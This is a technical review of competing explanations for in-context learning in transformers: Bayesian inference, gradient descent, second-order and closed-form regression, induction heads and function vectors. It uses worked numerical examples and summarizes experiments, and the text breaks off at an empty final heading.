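Language models learn to infer a task from a list of examples, even though the ordinary text they train on rarely takes that form. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that models learn to do this because documents have a hidden theme or format that persists from sentence to sentence. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to work out which kind of document it is reading. Given a prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with German and Mahatma Gandhi with Indian, and then names Marie Curie, the model uses the same skill to predict "Polish". Zhou and colleagues credit this paper with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

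In the formal version, each document has a concept $\theta$ drawn at random from a prior. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, which moves randomly between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The probability of each move depends only on the current state. The language model receives only the tokens. A prompt consists of $n$ examples, each followed by a delimiter such as a line break. Each example has $k$ tokens, the last of which is the output. All the examples share one concept, $\theta^*$.

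Xie and colleagues assume that the language model has fitted the distribution of its training documents exactly. They can therefore study the posterior predictive distribution of the documents given a prompt, instead of the neural network itself. But prompts do not look like documents. A biography is unlikely to jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between examples is improbable even under the right concept. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the classical result on how a posterior concentrates, typically assumes independent observations or data that come from the model itself, and the prompts satisfy neither assumption.

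The proof compares each wrong concept $\theta$ with the right one. Let $S_n$ be the examples in the prompt and

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta^*)} .$$

Apart from the prior, the weight of $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ in the posterior is $e^{n\,r_n(\theta)}$. If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative number, this weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Two things affect $r_n(\theta)$. The tokens inside each example favor $\theta^*$ on average, while the joins between examples may favor $\theta$, though only by a bounded amount each. The distinguishability condition requires the first effect to outweigh the second for every wrong concept:

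$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\|\theta)>\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}}+\epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}} .$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}_j$ is the average divergence between the true distribution of an example's $j$-th token and the distribution under $\theta$. The term $\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$ bounds the error from the delimiters and is small when their probability is about the same under every concept. The term $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ bounds the error from the unusual way each example begins. If the left side exceeds the right by 0.5, the relative weight of the wrong concept eventually falls by a factor of at least $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ with each example, or about 150 over ten examples.

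Xie and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the model's most likely output becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows without limit, and its error becomes as low as any predictor could achieve. They also assume that $\theta^*$ is among the training concepts and that examples begin roughly as text does after a delimiter.

The condition is stricter than it looks. The term $\epsilon_{\text{start}}$ equals $\log(1/c_8)$, where $c_8$ is a lower bound on the probability of starting in any particular hidden state under the right concept. With 100 hidden states, $c_8$ can be at most 1/100, so each example has to supply more than $\log 100\approx4.6$ units of evidence against every wrong concept. This requirement covers the worst case, so in-context learning may succeed without meeting it.

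When the condition fails, the error is limited, because a concept that is hard to tell from $\theta^*$ makes similar predictions. Xie and colleagues show, under some further assumptions, that the excess error then falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$. Longer examples should therefore help, even if the extra text is unrelated to the mapping from input to output. They tested this with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a passage-completion task. Five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy, against 69.8% for five short ones and 69.6% when the short ones were repeated to match the length. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is weak support because it is only about one percentage point.

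### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC for a more controlled test. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities (such as a person) with one of ten properties (such as nationality), and a table assigns a token to every combination. The concept determines how properties follow one another. The dataset has 1,000 documents, generated from five concepts and totaling about 10 million tokens. The test prompts contained up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable output under the prompt's concept, so a perfect score was possible.

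The experimenters trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older type of network that has no attention and instead reads one token at a time, keeping a running summary of fixed size. All of them learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With 64 examples of 10 tokens, the results were as follows:

| Model | Loss on held-out documents (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy on prompts (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy on prompts (150-token vocabulary) |
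|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 99.2% |

A larger vocabulary makes the task easier because each token reveals more about the hidden state.

Training on a mixture of concepts was essential. A four-layer transformer trained on documents from only one concept did not improve with more examples in its prompt. Neither did one trained on random transitions, although it had seen every possible pair of successive tokens. Both results fit the Bayesian explanation, since inferring a concept would not have helped either model predict its training data.

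The four-layer transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from its training documents. A difference in priors can explain why the transformers of Garg and colleagues, by contrast, handled weight vectors they had never seen. A prior over five concepts allows only a choice among those five, while a Gaussian prior over weight vectors covers every possible vector. On the Bayesian view, recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one are the same operation with different priors.

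That explanation does not cover prompts that have probability zero under every training task, because Bayes' rule then requires division by zero, which leaves the posterior undefined. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, using small transformers that learn the rules of formal languages. According to the University of Cambridge announcement of a talk on this work, the transformers solved harder tasks than those in training, even where the posterior was undefined. Something other than the prior must determine what a model does in those cases, and the explanation suggested in the announcement is the way the tasks are composed of simpler parts.

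The table also shows a problem with the loss argument. On held-out documents the LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the two larger transformers, but on prompts it was 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate. The loss is an average over documents, and prompts contribute almost nothing to it because their joins are improbable. Two models can therefore be about equally close to the Bayesian optimum on documents but differ widely in accuracy on prompts. The theory cannot explain such differences because it assumes a perfect fit. Xie and colleagues leave the effect of architecture open, but suggest that LSTMs may do well because they resemble hidden Markov models.

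The four-layer transformer's accuracy also depended on the order of the examples, varying by 10 to 40 percentage points across all 24 orders of the same four examples. Exact inference can also depend on the order, since a hidden Markov model makes each part of a sequence depend on what came before. But the experiments compare the models' outputs with the right answer rather than the exact Bayesian prediction, so they don't show how much of the variation exact inference would also produce.

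The LSTM's success shows that this kind of in-context learning doesn't need attention. An LSTM cannot be running the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, in which attention layers take the gradient steps. But the LSTM and the transformers share the same training data and loss, which favor the same predictions in both. An explanation based on the data and loss can therefore help explain why in-context learning arises. It is less helpful for explaining how a transformer does it, because an explanation that fits two such different architectures equally well can't describe the internal steps of either.

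### Networks trained to give posterior predictions

The best evidence that a transformer's outputs can be Bayesian comes from Müller and colleagues, who turned the loss argument into a practical method. To do inference under some prior, they draw many artificial datasets from it, hide some of the outputs in each, and train a transformer to predict the hidden outputs from the rest. They call the result a prior-data fitted network. The method needs only samples from the prior, not a formula for the posterior. Given a real dataset, the network produces a predictive distribution in a single forward pass.

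They first tested it on Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions where the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. For these priors, the posterior predictive can be computed exactly. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. Its loss stayed close to the optimum for datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and got closer as the network trained on more datasets.

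This is stronger evidence for the output claim than agreement on a single number. A model's loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the average KL divergence, so the gap measures the mismatch over the whole predicted distribution. In the worked example, a network would have to match the variance of 2.5 as well as the prediction of 4.0. Gradient descent on the squared error gives a prediction but no variance, so anyone arguing that the network uses gradient descent would need another mechanism to explain the uncertainty.

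Müller and colleagues then made the settings of the Gaussian process unknown too, which leaves no exact formula. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations. It was more than 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, a sampler that explores possible settings through a long chain of steps. The network is unlikely to do Bayesian inference by running such a chain, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, too few to fit one. Müller and colleagues say their method models the predictive distribution "without ever instantiating the posterior", but this describes the training method, and the trained network might still form something equivalent to a posterior in its activations.

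*Universal priors* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion, inferring that its transformer performs approximate Bayesian inference. It studies estimation problems in which the prior is unknown, and trains the transformer on a mixture of a few randomly generated priors, for which the exact Bayesian estimator is easy to compute. The experimenters chose priors on which even that estimator has sizeable regret, or excess error, so that the two could not agree merely because both were nearly perfect. The transformer came "remarkably close" to the exact estimator. This comparison directly supports only the claim about the transformer's outputs, on data like the training data.

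### Two sources of error

A trained transformer is never exactly Bayesian, and Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate what training can improve from what it cannot. Let $f(x)$ be the true value at the query, without noise, and let $M$ be the model's prediction. The Bayesian prediction $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is the mean of $f(x)$ given the context, so the expected squared error for a given prompt splits into two parts with no cross term:

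$$\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-M)^2\mid D\right]=(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2+\mathrm{Var}\left(f(x)\mid D\right).$$

Wakayama and Suzuki average each part over prompts, calling the first average the Bayes Gap and the second the Posterior Variance. In the worked example, a model that answered 4.5 would have an expected squared error of $0.25+1.5=1.75$. Better training could remove the 0.25, but reducing the 1.5 would require more context examples.

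They then bound how fast each part shrinks. Part of the Bayes Gap falls as the product of the number of training prompts and the length of each prompt grows. Their result for the Posterior Variance covers training data that mix several families of tasks, such as linear and nonlinear regression. If each new example is, on average, evidence against every wrong family, the error from not knowing the family falls exponentially with the number of examples. This resembles the way wrong concepts lose weight in the proof of Xie and colleagues. The remaining error is at most the error due to the difficulty of the right family alone.

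Wakayama and Suzuki tested a GPT-2-style transformer on two regression families for which they could calculate the Bayesian prediction exactly. The Bayes Gap, which measures how far the transformer's predictions are from the Bayesian ones, generally shrank with more and longer training prompts. After enough training, the transformer's error closely followed the Bayesian predictor's, and within a few examples it approached the error of a predictor given the correct family from the start.

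The split alone does not fully support the paper's title because, as Wakayama and Suzuki point out, the identity holds for any model. In the worked example, a model that always output zero would have a gap of 16 and the same Posterior Variance of 1.5. The identity therefore measures a model's distance from Bayesian prediction but does not imply that the distance is small. The evidence that it is small comes from the bound and the experiments.

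The bound applies to a simplified transformer that gives every context example equal attention. It averages a set of learned features over the examples and passes the average, together with the query, to a feed-forward network. This model can't weight examples by their dot products with the query, as the gradient-descent construction does, but it can approximate the same Bayesian answer. In the worked example, the features $x_iy_i$ and $x_i^2$ would be enough. Their averages are 4 and 2.5, and a feed-forward network that also had the number of examples could compute $3\cdot4/(2.5+\frac12)=4.0$.

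The split also bears on the results on gradient descent. No model can alter the Posterior Variance, so minimizing the expected squared error is the same as minimizing the Bayes Gap. Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best single layer of linear attention takes one gradient step, which means that a gradient step is also as close as such a layer can come to Bayesian prediction. The two accounts are compatible in this case, since Bayesian inference specifies the target and gradient descent describes how a limited architecture approaches it.

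### De Finetti's theorem

There is also an argument for the Bayesian view that doesn't depend on training. It rests on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable sequences, those whose probability does not depend on the order of their items. If a sequence can continue indefinitely and is exchangeable at every length, then, under mild conditions, its probability has the form

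$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)=\int\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(z_i\mid\theta)\Big)\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The sequence behaves as if chance had first drawn a hidden $\theta$ from a prior $\pi$ and then drawn every item independently, given $\theta$.

A model that predicts a sequence one item at a time also assigns a probability to the whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each successive item. If these sequence probabilities are exchangeable, the theorem applies to the model itself, and the model's next prediction must be the posterior predictive for the prior $\pi$.

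*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) credits the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár with describing such prediction as implicit Bayesian inference in 2022. *Pre-training and in-context learning IS Bayesian inference a la De Finetti* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to training. It describes pretraining as empirical Bayes, in which the data determine the prior, and generating further items as posterior inference.

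Even an urn of colored balls can match Bayesian predictions exactly. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Balls are drawn at random, one at a time, and each is returned with another of the same color. After $r$ red balls in $n$ draws, the probability that the next is red is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees $r$ heads in $n$ flips assigns the same probability to heads on the next flip.

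The theorem also does not guarantee that the predictor learns anything. A predictor that gives heads a probability of one half regardless of earlier flips is exchangeable, and hence Bayesian, with a prior that puts all its probability on the coin being fair. The prior in de Finetti's theorem is whatever reproduces the predictor's outputs, and it need not be sensible or match the training tasks.

A predictor can ignore the order of the examples and still fail this requirement. Take one that gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever side of the coin has come up more often, and one half to each when they are tied. Its predictions depend only on the counts, but it gives heads, heads, tails a probability of $0.5\cdot0.9\cdot0.1=0.045$, and heads, tails, heads a probability of $0.5\cdot0.1\cdot0.5=0.025$. No prior can reproduce these numbers. Researchers disagree about whether language models do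 better. Falck and colleagues report violations of a condition that exchangeability implies, while *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, finds broadly Bayesian updates from biased priors.

The theorem fits ordinary text poorly because changing the order of words changes the meaning. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that text is not exchangeable at the level of syntax, and apply the idea to document topics instead. The theorem fits lists of independent examples better. The loss argument doesn't depend on exchangeability, so it also covers the documents of Xie and colleagues, in which order matters.

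Where the theorem does apply, one can recover the implied prior from outputs alone, though a single prediction is not enough. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases for Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* notes that one-step predictions can't separate uncertainty about the hidden factor from randomness that would remain if the factor were known. For example, a predicted probability of one half for heads fits both a coin known to be fair and a coin equally likely to have two heads or two tails. If the model generates one flip and then predicts the next, the probability of heads is still one half under the first prior, but under the second the next flip is certain to match the first. Longer sequences of generated flips reveal more of the prior, but they only give information about the model's predictions, and the same method would recover a prior from the urn.

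A mechanistic claim also requires that some activations represent the posterior, change as each example arrives in the way Bayes' rule requires, and produce the prediction. Even then, it is not obvious what should count as representing a posterior. In the worked example, the sums $\sum_i x_iy_i=8$ and $\sum_i x_i^2=5$ determine the posterior completely, given the prior and the noise. A network could store these two numbers without representing any candidate value of $w$, and researchers could reasonably call this either Bayesian inference or ridge regression. Anyone looking for a posterior in a network's activations therefore has to decide beforehand whether two such sums would be enough.

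## The case for other mechanisms, or for several

A network that stored the two sums from the worked example, $\sum_i x_iy_i=8$ and $\sum_i x_i^2=5$, would still need to compute a prediction from them. Some researchers argue that transformers trained on regression use a much faster method than gradient descent. Others have traced components that copy from earlier text or carry a compact code for the task, and describing these components as gradient descent or Bayesian inference doesn't explain much about how they work.

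### Newton's method, layer by layer

Least squares in several dimensions requires the inverse of the matrix $S=X^{\top}X$. Newton's iteration finds an inverse with only multiplication and subtraction, starting from a rough guess $M_0$:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k .$$

In the worked example $S$ is 5 and its inverse is 0.2. From a guess of 0.1, Newton's iteration gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. The four guesses are too low by 50%, 25%, 6% and 0.4%, because each iteration squares the relative error. Multiplying each guess by 8 and by the query, 3, gives predictions of 2.4, 3.6, 4.5 and 4.78, which approach the least-squares answer of 4.8. Gradient descent from zero with $\eta/n=0.1$ gives the same four predictions after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, so each additional Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient steps needed to match it.

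In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), Fu, Chen and colleagues used this difference in speed as a test. They repeated the 12-layer set-up of Garg and colleagues. After training, they froze the network and fitted a new linear readout to each layer, so that every layer gave its own prediction. They looked for the number of Newton iterations, and the number of gradient steps, whose errors were most similar to each layer's.

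The predictions improved with depth. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added the equivalent of about three Newton iterations, and the last few layers essentially computed least squares. Gradient descent could also match the layers' predictions, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

The difference was just as clear on data that are hard for gradient descent. Fu and colleagues gave the inputs 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as when the variance was equal in all directions, whereas gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge. The fixed preconditioning that Ahn and colleagues found in trained layers would not have helped, because the directions changed with every prompt.

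This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method (one that uses the curvature of the loss), because BFGS, another such method, matched the layers in the same linear way. They also prove that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations with $k+8$ layers. A 12-layer model built to that design would run four iterations, but the trained model matched 21, so it must work differently. The comparison also relies on readouts that the original network doesn't have. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) describes the method as linear probing, which can't establish a causal claim.

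Defenders of gradient descent can reasonably reply that GD++, the variant that von Oswald and colleagues fitted to their deeper models, also corrects for curvature, and that it computes the correction from the prompt's inputs. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's iteration and reach second-order speed. They count this as support for their own view, though it could equally support the other side. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as gradient descent. If GD++ counts, the hypothesis still stands, but it no longer predicts the slow convergence that made it easy to test.

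Fu and colleagues also trained an LSTM on the same task. Its error was much higher than the transformer's, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones, like online gradient descent, which learns from one example at a time. Both networks had the same training data and loss, so something else must also help determine which algorithm a network learns.

### Least squares in closed form

A network that could divide would not need to iterate at all. With one input variable and an intercept, the least-squares prediction is

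$$\hat y=\bar y+\frac{C}{V}\,(x_q-\bar x),$$

where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and outputs, $V$ is the variance of the inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the outputs. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), $C$ and $V$ are both 1/4, and the prediction for the query 3 is $2.5+1.5=4$. (The earlier answer of 4.8 was for a line through the origin.)

Linear attention can compute $C$ and $V$, which are sums of products, but it can't divide one by the other. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) uses layer normalization for the division, an idea from Akyürek and colleagues. The construction has two layers and four numbers per token. The first layer subtracts the averages. The second writes $V$ and $-V$ into two of the four slots, and much smaller numbers proportional to $C(x_q-\bar x)$ and its negative into the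 other two. Layer normalization then divides all four numbers by their standard deviation. Because $V$ and $-V$ are much larger than the other two, the standard deviation is almost exactly $V/\sqrt2$, so the small slots end up holding the quotient in the formula.

To test whether networks learn this solution in training, Hagiwara trained ten of them on prompts of 50 examples, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights toward zero. If a network divides this way, the reciprocal of the standard deviation in its second layer normalization should correlate with $1/V$ across prompts. The correlation was above 0.9 in only two runs. In the most accurate run it was 0.51, so that network probably used another method.

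The construction assumes a long prompt, because the query distorts the averages in a short one. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, removes this assumption by masking the query out of the sums. Again two runs in ten had a correlation above 0.9, but this time one of them was also the most accurate, with an average squared error of 0.000058. Four steps of gradient descent on the slope, with the best learning rate, leave an error of 0.000061. These errors are too close to tell the two methods apart, so the evidence for the closed form is the correlation inside the network. Hagiwara suggests that a network this small may learn the closed form because it has too few layers for enough gradient steps, and that larger networks might differ. He also trained the networks on the least-squares predictions instead of the actual outputs,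 which made the closed form easier to find.

### Several algorithms in one model

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Transformers as Statisticians* that a single transformer can implement several algorithms and choose among them based on the prompt. The question of which algorithm a transformer runs may therefore have more than one answer.

They construct two ways for a transformer to choose an algorithm. In the first, the transformer checks a simple statistic of the examples before it fits anything. It can use this to tell regression from classification and apply linear or logistic regression accordingly. In the second, it fits ridge regression with several penalties to some of the examples, tests each fit on the rest, and uses the one with the lowest error.

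Their experiments suggest that trained transformers have a similar ability. They trained one transformer on regression problems with two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5, each with a different best ridge penalty. Given 20 examples, the transformer came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and did better than ridge regression with any single penalty. Transformers trained on only one noise level did well at that level and worse at the other.

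This argument for several algorithms is compatible with both of the main views. Bai and colleagues build their ridge and logistic regressions out of gradient steps, with $L+1$ layers for $L$ steps. A Bayesian who did not know the noise level would also adapt to it, but by averaging the predictions for the possible noise levels, whereas a selector would choose one. Suppose the noise variance in the worked example is either 1 or 4, and the two are equally probable given the examples. The corresponding ridge predictions are 4.0 and 2.7, so a selector gives one of these, while the Bayesian answers 3.3. Low error at both noise levels doesn't show which method a trained transformer uses, because with enough examples one noise level becomes far more probable than the other and the two methods' answers converge.

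### Induction heads

Researchers who study language models often look for the components that in-context learning depends on and try to work out what each one does, rather than proposing an algorithm and comparing its outputs with the model's.

The best-known component of this kind is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues first described. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and an induction head continues a pattern by copying. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and "Marie" appears again later, the head attends to the earlier "Curie" and raises the probability that "Curie" comes next. This takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer copies a record of the preceding token into each token's residual stream, so the residual stream at "Curie" includes a record of "Marie". The induction head then attends to tokens whose record matches the current token.

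Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in language models. In small models, they found that induction heads form at the same point in training at which in-context learning improves, and that removing them impairs it. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. They attribute this to how the score works, because when removing a head makes ordinary prediction worse, context can help on more tokens.

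That score is the difference between the model's loss at the 500th token and its loss at the 50th. It measures how much a longer context helps, which is broader than learning a task from examples. Literal copying can't complete "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", because "dog" isn't in the prompt. An induction head would have to match tokens by their role instead of their identity, or something else would have to supply the translation.

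### Function vectors

In 2023, two groups found a candidate mechanism, which Hendel, Geva and Globerson called a task vector and Todd, Li and colleagues called a function vector. When a language model reads a few pairs of opposites, certain attention heads produce an output characteristic of the task and largely independent of the particular words. Researchers can average this output over many such prompts and add the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples. The model then gives opposites. On this view, the examples identify a task that the model learned in training, and the model doesn't need to reduce a loss during the forward pass.

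*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt scored each head for induction by giving the model a random string of tokens followed by the same string again, and measuring how strongly the head attended, during the repeat, to the token that came next in the first copy. To score a head for function vectors, they shuffled the outputs among a prompt's examples, so that the pairs no longer showed the task, and then replaced the head's activation with its average from intact prompts. The score was the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer.

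The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped, and in seven models they didn't overlap at all. Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, particularly in larger models. When they spared the function-vector heads, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Much of the apparent conflict between the two findings therefore comes from using the name "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

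The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but selected induction heads for their attention to random strings. They reduced this advantage by selecting heads on one set of tasks and measuring accuracy on another. Induction may also matter more during training than in the finished model. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores that later declined, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

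The experiments on function vectors show which heads carry information about the task, but not how the model works out the task from the examples. A Bayesian could reasonably suggest that a function vector encodes a posterior over tasks.

### Two circuits and four phases

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced both kinds of mechanism from input to output in a model small enough to examine completely. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains whose states are visible instead of hidden. Each chain has ten states and a table with the probability of every move. They drew $K$ tables at random before training and generated each training sequence from one of them, so $K$ measures how varied the training tasks are.

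A model can predict such sequences in four ways. It can rely on its examples alone or try to recognize one of the $K$ stored chains, and for either purpose it can count single states or pairs of neighboring states. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for instance, A makes up four of the seven states, but the states that followed A were B, C and B. Counting single states therefore makes A the most likely next state, while counting pairs makes B the most likely.

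| Strategy | Evidence in the sequence | Source of the prediction | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Single states | Their frequencies in the sequence | Early in training, for almost every $K$ |
| 1-Mem | Single states | Tables of the chains that fit best | After 1-Gen, if $K$ is below about 94 |
| 2-Mem | Pairs of states | Tables of the chains that fit best | Late in training, if $K$ is below about 7,000 |
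| 2-Gen | Pairs of states | What followed the current state before | After 1-Gen, if $K$ is above about 94 |

Gibson and colleagues compared the models' outputs with the exact predictions of all four strategies throughout training. They then traced the circuits by replacing the vector carried by one connection at a time with an average and measuring how much the output changed.

The 2-Gen strategy uses an induction head. First-layer attention records each state's predecessor, and second-layer attention finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed them.

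The 2-Mem strategy uses a different circuit, which the researchers call a task recognition head. The first layer turns every pair of neighboring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i)$. The second attention layer doesn't search for matches, but simply averages these vectors over the whole sequence:

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, which the last MLP combines with the current state $s_n$ to give the next-state probabilities. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear code for the pairs would lose the information about which state followed which.

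An intervention supports this description. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the model processed a sequence from another chain, the model's predictions followed the first chain's table. Linear decoders also recovered the posterior over the $K$ chains from the task vector better than they recovered the counts of pairs. These results are stronger evidence for Bayesian inference inside a network than matching outputs would be, but they apply to only one of the two circuits.

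### What decides which circuit appears

The two thresholds have different causes. Near $K=94$, the result depends on whether the induction head or the memorizing circuit starts to predict well first during training, because that circuit then receives more of the gradient, which holds the other back. The induction head takes about the same time to form whatever the number of chains, but memorizing chains takes longer when there are more of them. When the researchers trained 64 networks with $K=94$ that differed only in their random starting weights, some formed an induction head quickly, and others had not formed one by the end of training.

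To test this explanation, they slowed the network's learning of attention to previous states without changing what it could compute, which roughly doubled the threshold. They also made memorizing easier by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain, which raised the threshold about tenfold.

The race can be so decisive because the induction head forms abruptly. One part of the head records each state's predecessor and the other searches those records, so each is almost useless without the other. Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to a version with eight main parameters and found two slight statistical biases in the sequences that push both parts in the right direction from the start. Progress is slow until both parts are fairly strong, and then the loss drops sharply.

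The upper threshold reflects how many chains a network can store. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, a network first learns the general strategy but eventually memorizes the chains, which lowers its training loss further. In a simplified model of the task recognition head, the storage limit depended mainly on the length of the task vector and the depth of the last MLP, and removing one hidden layer from that MLP cut the limit by a factor of ten. The figure of 7,000 was extrapolated from how long networks took to start memorizing. A second estimate, based on the share of chains they memorized, was about 5,000.

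With a long enough task vector and enough different chains, the simplified model also learned to handle new chains, although it could not form an induction head. Two networks could therefore use the same strategy and make the same near-optimal predictions with quite different circuits.

### What this view predicts

The idea that transformers use several mechanisms could fit almost any result unless its defenders state in advance which mechanism should appear where. The work on Markov chains does this, and some of its predictions differ from those of both the gradient descent and Bayesian views.

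One prediction is that how fast different parts of a network learn can change the algorithm, even with the same architecture and training data. Neither the Bayesian loss argument nor a construction for gradient descent explains why slowing learning in one part should matter. Gibson and colleagues found such an effect when they shifted the lower threshold. They also found that between the thresholds, a network first handles new chains well and then loses this ability as training continues on the same data. A Bayesian whose prior covers only the $K$ training chains would never have been able to handle new chains well.

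If in-context learning relies on several mechanisms, damage to it should also be selective. Disabling one set of attention heads could destroy the ability to learn a task from examples but leave most of the benefit of a longer context, and disabling another set could do the reverse. If a single procedure were responsible for all in-context learning, disabling its parts should harm every form of it. Yin and Steinhardt's results partly fit the selective pattern, although the sets of heads differed less in their effect on the benefit of a longer context as models grew.

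The view also implies that a model's success on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones. A task vector that only selects among stored tasks can't represent a new one, so a model that relied on it would do well on translation or opposites and fail on a rule it had never seen. If the model also succeeded on the new rule, researchers should find either a different circuit or a task vector with enough capacity to encode the rule itself. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 100 numbers for a chain with ten states, one for each entry in the transition table.

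## What matching outputs can show, and what happens outside the training distribution

On familiar data, gradient descent and Bayesian inference can be hard to tell apart. In the earlier example, which used the points (1, 2) and (2, 3) and the query 3, one gradient step with a learning rate of 1/3 and the posterior mean both predict 4.0. If the second point is (3, 3) instead, the gradient step predicts 5.5 and the posterior mean predicts 3.0.

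With a single weight, the two predictions are

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\,x_q\sum_i x_iy_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x_q\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2+1}.$$

They are equal whenever $\sum_i x_i^2+1=n/\eta$. Here $n/\eta$ is 6, so they agree on every prompt whose squared inputs add up to 5. An experimenter who kept the inputs at 1 and 2 could try a thousand different outputs and queries without finding a difference, but would find one after changing one input to 3.

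A model that predicts 3.0 on the second prompt is not taking that gradient step. It could be computing the posterior mean or taking a smaller gradient step, with $\eta/n=1/11$. The smaller step would predict only 2.2 on the first prompt, so the experimenter can exclude it too if the learning rate must be the same for both prompts. An algorithm that matches the model's outputs on some prompts may still not be the one the model uses, and a mismatch on a well-chosen prompt can rule it out.

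Random prompts from the training distribution are often badly suited to telling algorithms apart. A long list of Gaussian inputs varies about equally in every direction, so a single fixed step size works well for almost all such lists. According to the formula from Ahn and colleagues, the best single gradient step in 20 dimensions leaves an error of only 0.01 with 2,000 examples. Least squares leaves no error, but a difference that small would be hard to detect.

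### What a model computes, and by which steps

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it. The Bayesian account is mostly about what a model computes and the gradient descent account is mostly about how, so both can be true of the same model.

In the worked example, the posterior mean minimizes half the sum of the squared errors on the examples plus $\tfrac12w^2$, a penalty that comes from the prior. Gradient descent can minimize the same quantity. The gradient is $6w-8$, and steps of size 0.1 from $w=0$ give predictions of 2.4, 3.4, 3.7 and 3.9, which approach 4.0. On the examples (1, 2) and (3, 3), the same procedure predicts 3.3, 2.97 and 3.003. A network that ran it for enough layers would produce Bayesian outputs by gradient descent.

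The two views conflict when either is made more specific. Gradient descent on the squared errors alone has no prior, so its predictions should differ from Bayesian inference wherever the prior matters. For instance, if every training task had only positive weights, Bayesian inference would never use a negative weight, but gradient descent might. The views also conflict if the Bayesian claim is that the network weighs candidate tasks one by one, because gradient descent involves different steps.

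### What each account predicts for unfamiliar data

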